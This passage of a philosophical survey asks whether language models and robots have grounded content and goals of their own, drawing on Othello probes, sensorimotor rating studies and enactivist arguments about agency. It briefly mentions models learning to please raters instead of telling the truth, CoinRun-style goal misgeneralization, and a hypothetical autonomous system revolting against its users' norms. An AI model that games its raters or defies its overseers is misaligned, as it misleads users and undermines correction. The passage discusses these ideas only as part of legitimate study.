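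But raters reward what they believe, so a rater who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital will mark "Canberra" down. Training on ratings therefore doesn't fully distinguish true answers from answers that raters accept, much as training in CoinRun didn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The reward follows the facts more closely if raters look things up, or if software checks answers to math and programming problems.

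Schüle (2024) raises a different doubt in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, which is that feedback training mainly controls a model's output without much altering its internal representations, and that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. This is less damaging than it seems, because selection can preserve a useful state as well as create one. Natural selection still favours hearts that pump blood, though it shaped them long ago. But this reply works only if feedback training preserves the state *because* of the information it carries, and a state could also survive just because nothing disturbed it.

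These two cases are hard to tell apart. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) separate the question of what a mechanism contributes now from the question of why training kept it. In a pilot study of word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a network, they found evidence that a mechanism contributed to present performance but couldn't establish that training had kept it for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière may well be right that feedback training can supply content, but a model's answers alone aren't enough evidence to show that it has done so for a particular state.

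### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone might sometimes be enough, most plausibly in a domain with strict rules, such as a board game. A network that has to predict legal moves would do better if it kept track of the board. Training would therefore favour internal states that carry information about the board, even though it rewards only prediction.

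In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, of the same type as a language model, to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, with no rules and no picture of a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

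They then trained other small networks, called probes, to read from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about only 1.7% of the squares. Probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26%. (They could do that well because even an untrained network passes on some information about earlier moves.)

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's activity until the probe read a board with one disc altered. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 when they left the activity alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network couldn't have memorised what to do on those boards, so it was evidently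 using its record of the position to work out which moves were legal.

Very simple probes, which only add up weighted activity, did badly at telling black discs from white in the model's record. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues used equally simple probes to tell the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, and these were right about 99% of the time. The record's form therefore differed slightly from what Li and colleagues had expected, which is a mild example of Coelho Mollo and Millière's warning that a model's content might not line up with human concepts.

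The experiment also shows that patterns in text can't settle which of two opposite corners a label refers to. Othello's starting position looks the same after the board is turned halfway round, so if the squares had been labelled from the opposite corner, lists of random games would have had exactly the same statistics and the network would have learned the same things. The network still has a detailed, usable record of how all the squares are related, which is far more than the octopus's habit of matching similar wording.

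Language about the real world is much less tidy. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who made grids out of text characters, with a special character whose position illustrated words such as "left" and "right". After a few examples, GPT-3 could apply the words to new grids, even when Patel and Pavlick had rotated the whole scheme. Smaller models couldn't generalise to the rotated grids. After seeing examples of the numerical codes that computers use for colours, GPT-3 could also give the codes for other colours.

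This suggests that GPT-3's representations of colours and directions have roughly the same structure as the colours and directions themselves. But Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think matching structure is enough for content, because almost any set of states can be matched to something. The Othello result is stronger, since changing the internal record changed the predictions accordingly. But Othello is a special case, because a complete list of moves determines exactly what is on the board, while no collection of writing about Paris determines exactly what is in the city.

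### Meaningless outputs

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that what a language model produces has no meaning, because meaning requires intentions and language models don't have the right ones. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the cricket bat, but what she said is false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that if nobody meant either, nothing would make the sentence about one or the other.

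One of their reasons for denying that a model could mean either kind of bat is that it encodes "bat" as the same vector in both cases. This is true only at the start. As the network processes a passage, it repeatedly adjusts each word's vector according to the surrounding words. In Schüle's example, "play" ends up with different representations in "the children play" and "theatrical play". A model is therefore in a different state when it produces "bat" after a story about a cave than after a report of a cricket match.

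They also point out that the same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and that nothing in it records which it is processing. But a nerve cell in the visual system receives pulses much like those in the auditory system, and nothing in the cell records that they came from an eye. People can see anyway, so the lack of such a record is a weak reason to think that a network's states can't be about anything.

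The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are quite modest. Sita doesn't have to think about what she is trying to communicate, as long as her thought that the animal is in the window explains why she says so. On this definition, researchers could look for something like an intention by finding a state about bats, changing it, and seeing whether the model's words change to match. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the state was about bats, so their argument about intentions depends on the same disagreement about content.

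Their claim that assertion requires an intention is more plausible. They adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like a sentence. A passer-by may read it and even learn something from it, but the ant hasn't told anyone anything. Even if a language model likewise tells no one anything, its internal states could still have content. Someone who mumbles about a bat in her sleep may be dreaming of one, though she isn't telling anybody about it.

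Other philosophers deny that reference requires much of an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, but this false claim is all Lucy believes about Peano. When she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model can inherit reference in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that Lucy must intend to use the name as those people did. If she gave the name to her pet aardvark, she would no longer be talking about the mathematician.

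A language model doesn't seem to need an explicit intention to do something similar. Its training makes it continue the existing use of a name, and if a user tells it that "Peano" is now the name of an aardvark, it will use the name differently. Whether this amounts to an intention is partly a matter of definition, but the model does track the distinction Kripke wanted the intention to explain.

### Borrowed grounding

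Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a less severe view. They argue that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it, by using text that people have already grounded. To make this precise, they compare two ways of getting from a question to claims about the world. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them. Or she can put the question to a language model and interpret what comes out. If *h* is her situation, including what she knows and wants to find out, the model's answer is sound when

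*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*)

*P*_AI(*h*) is the set of claims a reader would find in the model's answer, and *P*_human(*h*) is the set a suitably informed person could draw from the texts. Suppose the texts support the claims that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that it is inland. An answer that makes either claim or both is sound. An answer that calls Canberra the capital but puts it on the coast is unsound because the second claim isn't in *P*_human(*h*). Floridi and colleagues call this a hallucination.

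In this scheme, people also have direct experience of the world, and the model doesn't. The argument assumes that a system without such experience has no grounding of its own. The comparison can't test this assumption, because by design it leaves out how the model works inside, and it is always the user who turns the output into claims. The comparison also measures agreement with the texts, so a model that repeats a mistake found in all of them counts as sound.

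"Borrowed" still describes where a language model's information comes from, and Coelho Mollo and Millière wouldn't disagree. But they dispute that content from other people must remain theirs. A student's thought about uranium gets its content from somebody else, as the blue stripe on the map does. Unlike the stripe, though, the thought doesn't need anyone to interpret it once her teacher has explained uranium to her. The states of the Othello network seem more like the student's thought in this respect, because they guide the network's predictions whether or not anyone reads them with a probe.

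### Relations among words

Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that a word's meaning can come from its role in a system of concepts. This account works well for "and". Someone who can infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and can infer each of those from "it is cold and wet", seems to know everything about what "and" means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical switch can follow the same pattern without meaning anything, so the words on either side of "and" must already have a meaning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* adds that, for a word like "dog", indefinitely many networks of concepts could be equally coherent, and that something outside them has to determine which one fits our world.

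*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) defends a more careful version. Rhee accepts that a model's words inherit their reference from people, but thinks it misleading to picture reference as a single link between a word and a thing. A model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and it connects "Golden Gate Bridge" with a particular city and history. Rhee calls such a set of connections a referential profile. People's dealings with the world shape how words relate to each other in their writing, and training turns these relations into numerical ones that the model can use.

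The key premise is that reference consists in such a profile, and much of Rhee's support for it comes from how we recognise reference in other people. We can't look into their minds, so we notice whether they answer questions, draw distinctions and accept corrections. This is how we find out that someone is talking about Paris, but it may not be what makes her words refer to Paris. The octopus could pass many of the same tests. Rhee's account is more convincing as an explanation of how a model uses inherited content, because a historical link to Paris alone wouldn't help it tell the two cities apart.

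### Representing something without wanting it

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks Coelho Mollo and Millière what it would achieve for a text-trained model to have states about the world. The question is fair, and they don't claim that such states amount to understanding. But having such states would at least be a necessary first step towards having goals. The household machine can't aim at a father's happiness unless one of its states is about his happiness, and not only about the word "happiness" or his daughter's approval.

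Representing the world would be only a first step toward having a goal, as the Othello network shows. The network tracks every disc on the board but has no tendency to win, because it learned from players who moved at random. Li and colleagues trained another version on championship games, and it predicted the moves of people who wanted to win. If those people had been trying to lose, the same training would have produced a network that predicted losing moves, and it would have needed much the same record of the board. That record is like the detective's list in the supermarket, which describes what the shopper buys, whereas a goal of winning would have to guide the network's moves as the shopper's list guides his purchases.

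A model can represent a goal without having it. A model predicting the next chapter of a novel about a poisoner predicts better if it keeps track of whom he wants to kill. A state that tracks this is about the poisoner's goal, but it doesn't give the model a wish to kill anyone, just as following the plot doesn't give the reader one.

On Butlin's account of how learning produces goals, text prediction differs from reinforcement learning in that a prediction doesn't affect the network's next input. In feedback training, by contrast, the model writes a whole answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward depends on the finished answer. By Butlin's reasoning, such a model could acquire a goal as well as content. The goal might be to give true answers or to give answers that raters will accept, and the two would lead to different behaviour only where the raters are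 wrong.

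## A language model given cameras and motors

Engineers can train a language model on pictures as well as text, and then train it to control a robot. Comparing such models with text-only ones gives some idea of how much sensing and acting add to a model's concepts. Whether sensing and acting also give a model a goal of its own is a separate question.

### Rating flowers

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave four language models questions that psychologists had already asked thousands of people about 4,442 English words. Seven questions were not directly about the senses or the body, such as how positive a word is or how easy it is to imagine what it stands for. Six were about how much people experience something through a particular sense, such as smelling a flower, and five were about how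 much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. ChatGPT at first kept answering that it had no body, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience each thing.

People don't fully agree with one another about such ratings either, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of questions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

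| Kind of question | Questions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or body | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worst on movement, perhaps because people seldom describe their movements in writing.

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text. To see whether the images had helped, Xu and colleagues used people's ratings to work out how closely each question is related to vision. Ease of imagining, for example, is closely related to vision, but taste isn't. The more closely a question was related to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between questions, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM.

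This is only suggestive, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and the companies hadn't published enough for anyone to isolate the cause. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4.

Newer models still do worst on the senses. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models on similar ratings of 751 nouns. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement and two groups of people would reach about 0.87. In both of the pairs of Qwen3 models tested with and without vision, the text-only model did better (0.70 against 0.52 for the larger pair). The models in each pair may also have differed in other training, so this doesn't show that vision did any harm.

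Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The best correlation with people's answers was only 0.38. The models mentioned sights and movements about as often as people did, but far fewer feelings and other inner states, which made up 32.5% of people's answers and 13.5% of GPT-5.4's. Part of the cause seems to be the training that turns a model into an assistant, since two models mentioned inner states more often before that training than after it. This complicates the reading an enactivist might give, that the gap is a sign that nothing matters to the models.

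A high score on these tests doesn't require any senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings. The model can process images, but before this training its ratings of how visual things are had almost no relation to people's. On words it hadn't trained on, the similarity between its overall pattern of sensory and motor ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72, although it had never smelled or touched anything. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its English ones. Training on the same information as questions and answers helped much less, so the model may partly have learned how to fill in a rating scale.

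### The same model with and without pictures

A fairer test is to train a copy of a language model on images, then compare it with the original on text alone. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) did this in *A Failure of Imagination*, using a task that is easy with a drawing but hard from text. A short program lists the coordinates of some lines in a shuffled order, and the model has to count the rectangles and trapeziums they form. The vision-trained models did much better when they were given the finished drawing. With only the program, they did no better than the text-only originals, and probes found no more visual structure in their internal states than in those of the originals.

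Singh and colleagues then trained a vision model to produce, from the program alone, the internal states it would have had if given the drawing. Its counts became much more accurate, even though this training never included the right answers. So a model can use what it learns from pictures when it works with text, but the usual training doesn't teach it to.

Other comparisons have found small benefits. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, used brain scans of 52 people reading 148 sentences to measure how well each model's internal activity predicted the readers' brain activity. In all three pairs of models, vision training made practically no difference overall. In two pairs, the vision-trained model had an advantage that grew as the sentences became more visual, though this explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between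 sentences. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, found that vision-trained models were often better at text questions that depend on what kind of thing something is. The models' knowledge of the categories was about the same, but vision training helped them use it.

These results fit better with the idea that text already captures much of the structure of the visible world, as GPT-3's results with colours and directions suggested. If a model's words had no meaning until it could see, we would expect stronger results. The results provide much less evidence about movement, because all these models had learned to see but not to move.

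### Turning pictures and instructions into movement

A vision-language-action model is a network that controls a robot. Engineers usually start with a model that has already learned from text and images on the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the result as a policy that takes in three things and gives a probability to each possible series of movements:

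*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ | *I*, *L*, *q*)

*I* is the current picture from one or more cameras, *L* is an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and *q* is the state of the robot's joints. The network turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers like those it uses for words, so it can process the picture and the instruction together. It outputs a "chunk" of *n* movements, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. The robot carries these out, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, for example, takes about 0.06 seconds to compute a chunk of 16 movements, which the robot carries out in about 0.13 seconds at 120 movements a second.

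A network built to produce words can be made to produce movements in several ways. RT-2, the first model of this kind, represented them as text tokens. For example, if a gripper can move up to 10 centimetres either way along a line, an engineer can divide that range into 200 one-millimetre steps and give each step its own token. The network then predicts the next movement as it would the next word. Many newer models instead start with random numbers for a whole sequence of movements and adjust them over several rounds until they form a plausible, smooth motion.

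In 2026, the American robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π0.7, one of the most capable of these systems. Besides the instruction, π0.7 can receive a picture, generated by a smaller model, of how the scene should look a little later. The company says that π0.7 shows "initial signs" of combining skills in new ways. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company reports that π0.7 could fold shirts with a robot it had never used for that task, and did so as well as experienced human operators controlling that robot for the first time. It couldn't load a sweet potato into an air fryer by itself, but succeeded when someone talked it through the steps. The team had found only two episodes relevant to this task in the training data.

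The generated picture is a good candidate for a goal with content. It shows a situation that doesn't exist yet, and the robot moves to bring it about, like the shopper with his list. But the picture only specifies how things should look, so a wax sweet potato would match it as well as a real one. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some robot models with almost perfect test scores fail when the scene changes slightly. As with the CoinRun agent, success in familiar surroundings doesn't show what the robot was aiming at.

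Learning to move doesn't reliably make a model's concepts richer and may damage them. *VLA-Trace* (2026) cites earlier findings that training a vision-language model directly for robot control can degrade what it had learned about images and words. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found that most of the meaningful patterns survived this training, even though the network now output only movements.

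The way these models learn may limit what their words gain from movement. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) points out that in many of them, language mainly sets the goal, while training scores movements by physical distance. Two movements a few millimetres apart count as nearly the same, even if one picks up a cup and the other knocks it over.

### Thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers doubts that thought requires senses. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers 2024) defines a *pure thinker* as a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a "floating man" who comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, seeing nothing and with his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed. Unlike a pure thinker,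 though, the floating man is able to sense and just has nothing to sense.

Chalmers argues in three steps:

1. We can conceive of an AI system with no inputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. No theory of thought that we have good reason to accept supplies such a reason.

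The third step is the most controversial, because all thinking might have some hidden ingredient that depends on the senses. Chalmers considers several candidates and finds that the evidence supports only a weak version of each, on which *some* thoughts depend on the senses, the surroundings or the body. He discusses the enactive view that all thought involves motor action and replies that arithmetic may well require mental action but hardly requires the ability to move a body.

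Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker couldn't fully grasp "red" or "loud", and that it couldn't think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect it to him. A being that also exchanged text with people could get that connection from their words. He concludes that a lack of senses doesn't prevent language models from thinking, though he doesn't argue that they do think.

An enactivist can reply that Chalmers has answered a different theory. The autonomy-based version starts from self-maintenance, not motor action, and Chalmers says he is leaving aside arguments that thought requires biology. The enactivist can then ask what makes a state of the arithmetic system a *judgement* that one plus one is two. A judgement can be wrong, so it needs a norm to violate, and a system that maintains nothing has no norm of its own. A system that maintains itself adaptively has to detect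 when its condition is getting worse. Chalmers counts awareness of one's own body as sensing, so he would probably have to count this detection as sensing too. So if thought requires adaptivity, pure thinkers are impossible.

This reply is consistent but hard to believe when applied to arithmetic. Someone who thinks that seven plus five is thirteen is wrong whether or not the mistake puts her survival at risk. Teleosemantics also offers another source of norms, namely what a state was selected to do. The enactivist's case is much stronger for goals. Chalmers counts desires as a kind of thought, but nearly all his examples are judgements, and nothing in his description of the arithmetic system explains why it would want to prove anything.

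### What the robot has at stake

Enactivists can therefore accept that cameras and motors improve a model's concepts and still deny that they give the robot a goal of its own. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions for agency to language models. They conclude that the models fail the conditions of individuality and normativity and only partly meet that of interactional asymmetry. They think robots driven by such models come much closer to meeting the requirements of embodied theories of mind, though they wrote that it was too early to judge. Cameras and motors help most with interactional asymmetry, since the robot can change its physical surroundings. They don't make it produce its own parts or norms, and the simulated robots showed that a closed loop of sensing and moving isn't enough for that.

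A robot that learns from its own attempts could have a better claim to have goals. Most robot models learn largely by imitation, in which people operate the robot by remote control and the network learns to predict their commands. On Butlin's account, a network that only imitates isn't an agent. But in November 2025 Physical Intelligence published a model that also learned from its own attempts at the tasks. A second network estimated how well each attempt was going, and the robot learned which of its actions had turned out better than expected. Kadam and Parsa report that on the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, this training more than doubled the amount of work the robot completed and roughly halved its failures.

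Butlin could say that this robot has the goal of making espresso. An enactivist would answer that the company decided what counts as a good espresso, and that a bad one doesn't affect whether the robot can go on existing.

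## A chat assistant judged by enactivists

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT can help a couple plan a cheap wedding and point out that the marquee doesn't fit their budget. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about content, some of its states may well be about weddings and money. Enactivists disagree about whether any of the goals involved are the assistant's own, or whether they all come from the couple, the company and the writers of old wedding guides.

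Barandiaran and Almendros grant that language models comfortably qualify as agents if thinking means drawing inferences from representations of the world. Someone who reads a forecast of rain decides to take an umbrella because she knows what umbrellas are for, and a model can draw the same conclusion from the same text. Barandiaran and Almendros object that this view leaves out the difference between an action and a mere event, so they check ChatGPT against each of the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped to draw up.

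### ChatGPT and the conditions for agency

An agent has to be an individual that produces itself, or at least sustains itself. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say what that individual would be in ChatGPT's case. It might be the text of the conversation, which the software converts into a large table of numbers, or the network, a fixed series of operations that transforms whatever table it receives, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. People maintain all three, none of which does anything to rebuild itself. A company can also run one network in thousands of conversations at once, so it is largely up to us whether we count one assistant or thousands.

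Some training methods complicate this by feeding a model's output back into the model. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, then trains on the rewritten answers, so its activity helps to shape what it becomes. But people write the principles, and the network would last just as long without the training. Even a model that trained itself without help would be changing itself, which isn't the same as keeping itself in existence.

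*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) discusses whether AI built on language models could be alive, and reports an argument by De Collibus that it isn't. According to this argument, living things evolved intelligence as a means of staying alive, so a model's fluency isn't evidence either way about whether it is alive. De Collibus adds that people can switch a model off and restart it without its dying or coming back to life. This point is weaker, since a laboratory can do much the same to *E. coli* by freezing and thawing it.

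On the enactive account, an agent also needs norms of its own, which come from the risk that it will disintegrate. ChatGPT runs no such risk. Engineers chose the error measure and the reward that determine which answers count as better during training. After training, the network stays the same however good or bad its answers are.

Finally, an agent has to be the source of what it does. ChatGPT responds only when prompted, and the network keeps no trace of the exchange afterwards. Barandiaran and Almendros compare ChatGPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing.

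Barandiaran and Almendros compare the prompt to a push that sends the model rolling downhill. But each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that writes out a plan changes what its later output depends on. This is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues meant by acting. Giving a model lasting notes and tools strengthens the effect. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore count the condition of acting as partly met.

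### Purposeful and purpose-structured

The enactivists don't conclude that language models are trivial. They estimate that a person doing GPT-3's arithmetic by hand would need about 500 million years of 40-hour weeks to summarise one essay, and they warn that intuitions from Searle's Chinese room may not hold at that scale. They also think it needs explaining why the output seems purposeful, and they offer an explanation.

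A cook who wants to make dinner writes a recipe that puts chopping the onions before frying them. A model trained on millions of recipes picks up this kind of order and reproduces it in its own recipes. Barandiaran and Almendros call such output *purpose-structured*. Further training, including on people's ratings, keeps the output within limits that people can make sense of, so it is also *purpose-bounded*. But behaviour is *purposeful* only if a purpose guides it all the way through, as when the cook tastes the sauce because she cares how it turns out.

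They connect this with derived intentionality. The recipe gets its aboutness from the cook, and the model gets its aboutness from the recipe. A plan that the model writes and then follows gets its aboutness from the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière would dispute this as an account of content, but it could still be right about ownership.

"Purpose-structured" describes a pure text predictor well, but it fits less well once a model has also learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. This training rewards whatever reasoning ends in the right answer, including reasoning that nobody has written down. Barandiaran and Almendros think this training only gives the model more purpose-structured procedures. On Butlin's account, though, a system acquires a goal this way, because training reinforces each step because of what it leads to.

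An enactivist can reply that the engineers chose what counts as a right answer. Barandiaran and Almendros add that ChatGPT lacks the "essential concern or awareness for goal achievement" that living agents have. It isn't clear what this adds. If concern is a feeling, it goes beyond their three conditions, which even a bacterium can meet. If it means that failure threatens the system and the system responds to the threat, the condition about norms already covers it.

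They suggest that the lack of autonomy may be a safety feature rather than a defect, because a system that could make its own norms might revolt instead of adopting its user's.

### Models that notice their mistakes

Barandiaran and Almendros also cited ChatGPT's behaviour as evidence for their verdict. They wrote that its lack of norms showed in its inability to recognise its own failures, which often led to repetitive answers. It could usually find a mistake if someone asked it to look, but it never "realised" the mistake unprompted. They also pointed out that small errors add up when nobody corrects them. Their example is a cake-making agent that is right 98% of the time and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. An agent with a 98% chance of getting each step right would complete a 50-step recipe without error only about 36% of the time.

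This describes older systems. Current assistants often stop mid-calculation to correct a mistake nobody has pointed out. They can work for hours on a programming task, running the code, reading the error messages and trying something else. Catching mistakes makes a large difference on long tasks. If the cake-making agent noticed and fixed nine in ten of its errors, it would get each step right 99.8% of the time and the whole cake right about 90% of the time.

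The verdict still holds, because a system can correct its errors by a standard that isn't its own, as a spellchecker does. The model's standard still comes from its training, and nothing happens to the model if it leaves the mistake in. But Barandiaran and Almendros can no longer use ChatGPT's failure to notice errors as evidence. If that failure was a sign that ChatGPT had no norms, then noticing errors should be some sign that newer models do. It is more consistent to say that the verdict never depended on behaviour, but then nothing an assistant does in conversation could count against it.

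### Conversation with something at stake

Birhane and McGann (2024) apply enactivism to language. They argue that sensational claims about language models assume that a language is a complete thing which a model could capture, and that data could contain all of it. In their view, language is something people do, with three features that language models lack: embodiment, participation and precariousness. People talk with their faces and hands as well as their words. They adjust to each other, so a man may soften a remark halfway through because his sister has frowned. And they can lose a friend or a job if the conversation goes badly.

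Their main example is "algospeak", the coded vocabulary people use to stop moderation software from removing or hiding their posts. Someone who writes "unalive" instead of "kill" wants to reach other people and risks losing the means to do so.

A language model can learn what "unalive" means and invent similar words if asked, so algospeak doesn't mark a limit on what models can do with words. It shows more clearly why people needed the word, a reason the model doesn't share. Birhane and McGann also mention weaknesses of the chatbots of 2023, such as losing the thread of a conversation, that have become much less common. Assistants can now listen, speak and adapt to the person they are talking to, but better engineering has done least to supply precariousness.

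Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) wrote *Incorporating Machine-Others* with current products in mind, including assistants that manage calendars and join group chats. They still hold that language models lack autonomy, based on the same three conditions, but they are more interested in what happens to people who talk to the models.

Enactivists call it participatory sense-making when two people work out what something means together and the conversation takes a direction neither chose. This requires two autonomous agents, each with norms to defend. Cuffari and colleagues ask what a friend would do on hearing about the same problem for the eleventh time. The friend might get tired or start to worry, and may disagree with how the speaker describes the problem. An assistant can keep the same tone indefinitely. Its makers or users can configure it to disagree, but then its disagreement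 comes from a setting, not from any strain the conversation puts on it.

They propose the term *susceptive* sense-making, from a Latin verb meaning "to take up", for conversations in which only the human has anything at stake. The person supplies the meaning for both sides, somewhat as a reader helps create the narrator of a novel. They add that users of automatic insulin pumps sometimes speak on behalf of their pumps, even though the pumps are nothing like people.

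Cuffari and colleagues suspect that this makes more work for the person, even though talking to an assistant feels easy. In a study they cite, Rasenberg and colleagues looked at the chat logs of early ChatGPT users. Some users first announced that they had a request, and ChatGPT produced a long, useless answer before they could make it. This evidence is about early versions, and the extra work may well shrink as assistants get better at waiting and asking questions. But that wouldn't give an assistant anything to lose, so it wouldn't affect the argument about autonomy.

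### Froese's dilemma

Tom Froese, who had set out the requirements for enactive AI with Ziemke in 2009, now disagrees with this verdict. Froese (2026), in *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, argues that language models have put enactivists in a difficult position. Many of them held, in effect, that:

1. using language competently requires sense-making; and
2. sense-making requires a living body.

Language models use language competently without a living body, so either they are sense-makers despite lacking one, or competence with language doesn't require sense-making.

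Froese calls language models a "novel non-biological form of sense-maker" with an embodiment of their own that depends on technology. He is answering *The Blind Spot* (2024), a book by the physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser and the enactivist Evan Thompson. They maintain that no AI system comes close to "realizing relevance", which means picking out what matters in a situation from everything that doesn't. Froese thinks their position was convincing largely because earlier AI repeatedly failed to acquire common sense. He argues that language models have now solved that problem in practice, so it is harder to maintain that they are categorically mindless.

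Shortly before the book came out, Frank wrote in Big Think that lived experience is the precondition for all ideas and theories, and that calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" is a good example of forgetting this. Froese argues that accepting that competence and sense-making are completely separate would put the book's main claim at risk. If a system with no experience can talk as well as we do, it is harder to insist that human thinking is bound up with experience.

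Froese's view of neural networks has changed considerably. In 2019 Froese and Taguchi doubted that deep neural networks did anything fundamental about the problem of meaning. *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (Durt, Fuchs and Froese, 2023) argued that people were wrong to explain ChatGPT's abilities by crediting it with mental capacities, or even with a model of them. It proposed instead that much of the meaning of what people say lies in common patterns of use, and that a language model can reproduce the statistical outline of those patterns. A later version of the paper, *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* (Durt, Froese and Fuchs), dropped "against" from the title and presented the argument as "an alternative view".

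The 2023 explanation already offered a way to avoid the dilemma, because it accounts for a model's competence without calling the model a sense-maker. Improvements since then weaken arguments based on the models' failures much more than they weaken the idea that models work by capturing patterns in what people write, since a better model could simply have captured more of those patterns.

### Whether fluency is evidence

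Until recently, everyone who could hold a conversation was alive, so holding one was excellent evidence of a living mind. It is weaker evidence in a system trained on an enormous amount of writing by living people. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports a similar conclusion by O'Connor, that behavioural evidence alone can't settle whether language models take part in "language games", Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for the activities that give words their use.

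Still, enactivists and their allies had predicted that machines without a living perspective would never manage open conversation, and the fluency of chat assistants shows that the prediction was wrong. At least one of the two claims in Froese's dilemma is therefore false, but we can't tell which from fluency alone.

The claims don't have equal support. Autonomy-based enactivists built self-maintenance into the definition of sense-making, and they based their argument on bacteria, which have no language. The claim that language requires sense-making was partly a prediction that engineers would never build a fluent system without it. It seems more reasonable to give up the prediction than to change the definition, especially as nobody has found anything that a model's fluency helps it to maintain. Froese could reply that enactivists promised to explain human thought as well as bacteria, and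 that they would abandon much of this promise by giving up the prediction.

### What sense-making explains in people

Froese worries, then, that if models can talk without sense-making, sense-making doesn't help explain how people talk. This doesn't follow, because people and language models could become fluent in different ways. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, but flapping still explains how sparrows fly.

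Having something at stake in what they say may help children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. Barandiaran and Almendros put GPT-3's training text at about 200 billion words, which would take someone reading 200 words a minute for eight hours a day about 5,700 years to read. A child learns to talk in a few years, from people who feed her, play with her and tell her to stop. But she also has eyes, hands and an inherited brain, and this comparison can't separate their effects from the effect of having something at stake.

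Two other papers defend the role of the body in human language, and their claims can be true of people whatever is true of machines. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* argues that language models don't discredit the idea that human language depends on the body to varying degrees. "Linguistic competence" can mean a command of grammar or the ability to use language that develops through a child's own experience. *The experiential basis of concepts* argues that even our most abstract concepts remain connected to bodily experience and can affect how we feel and breathe.

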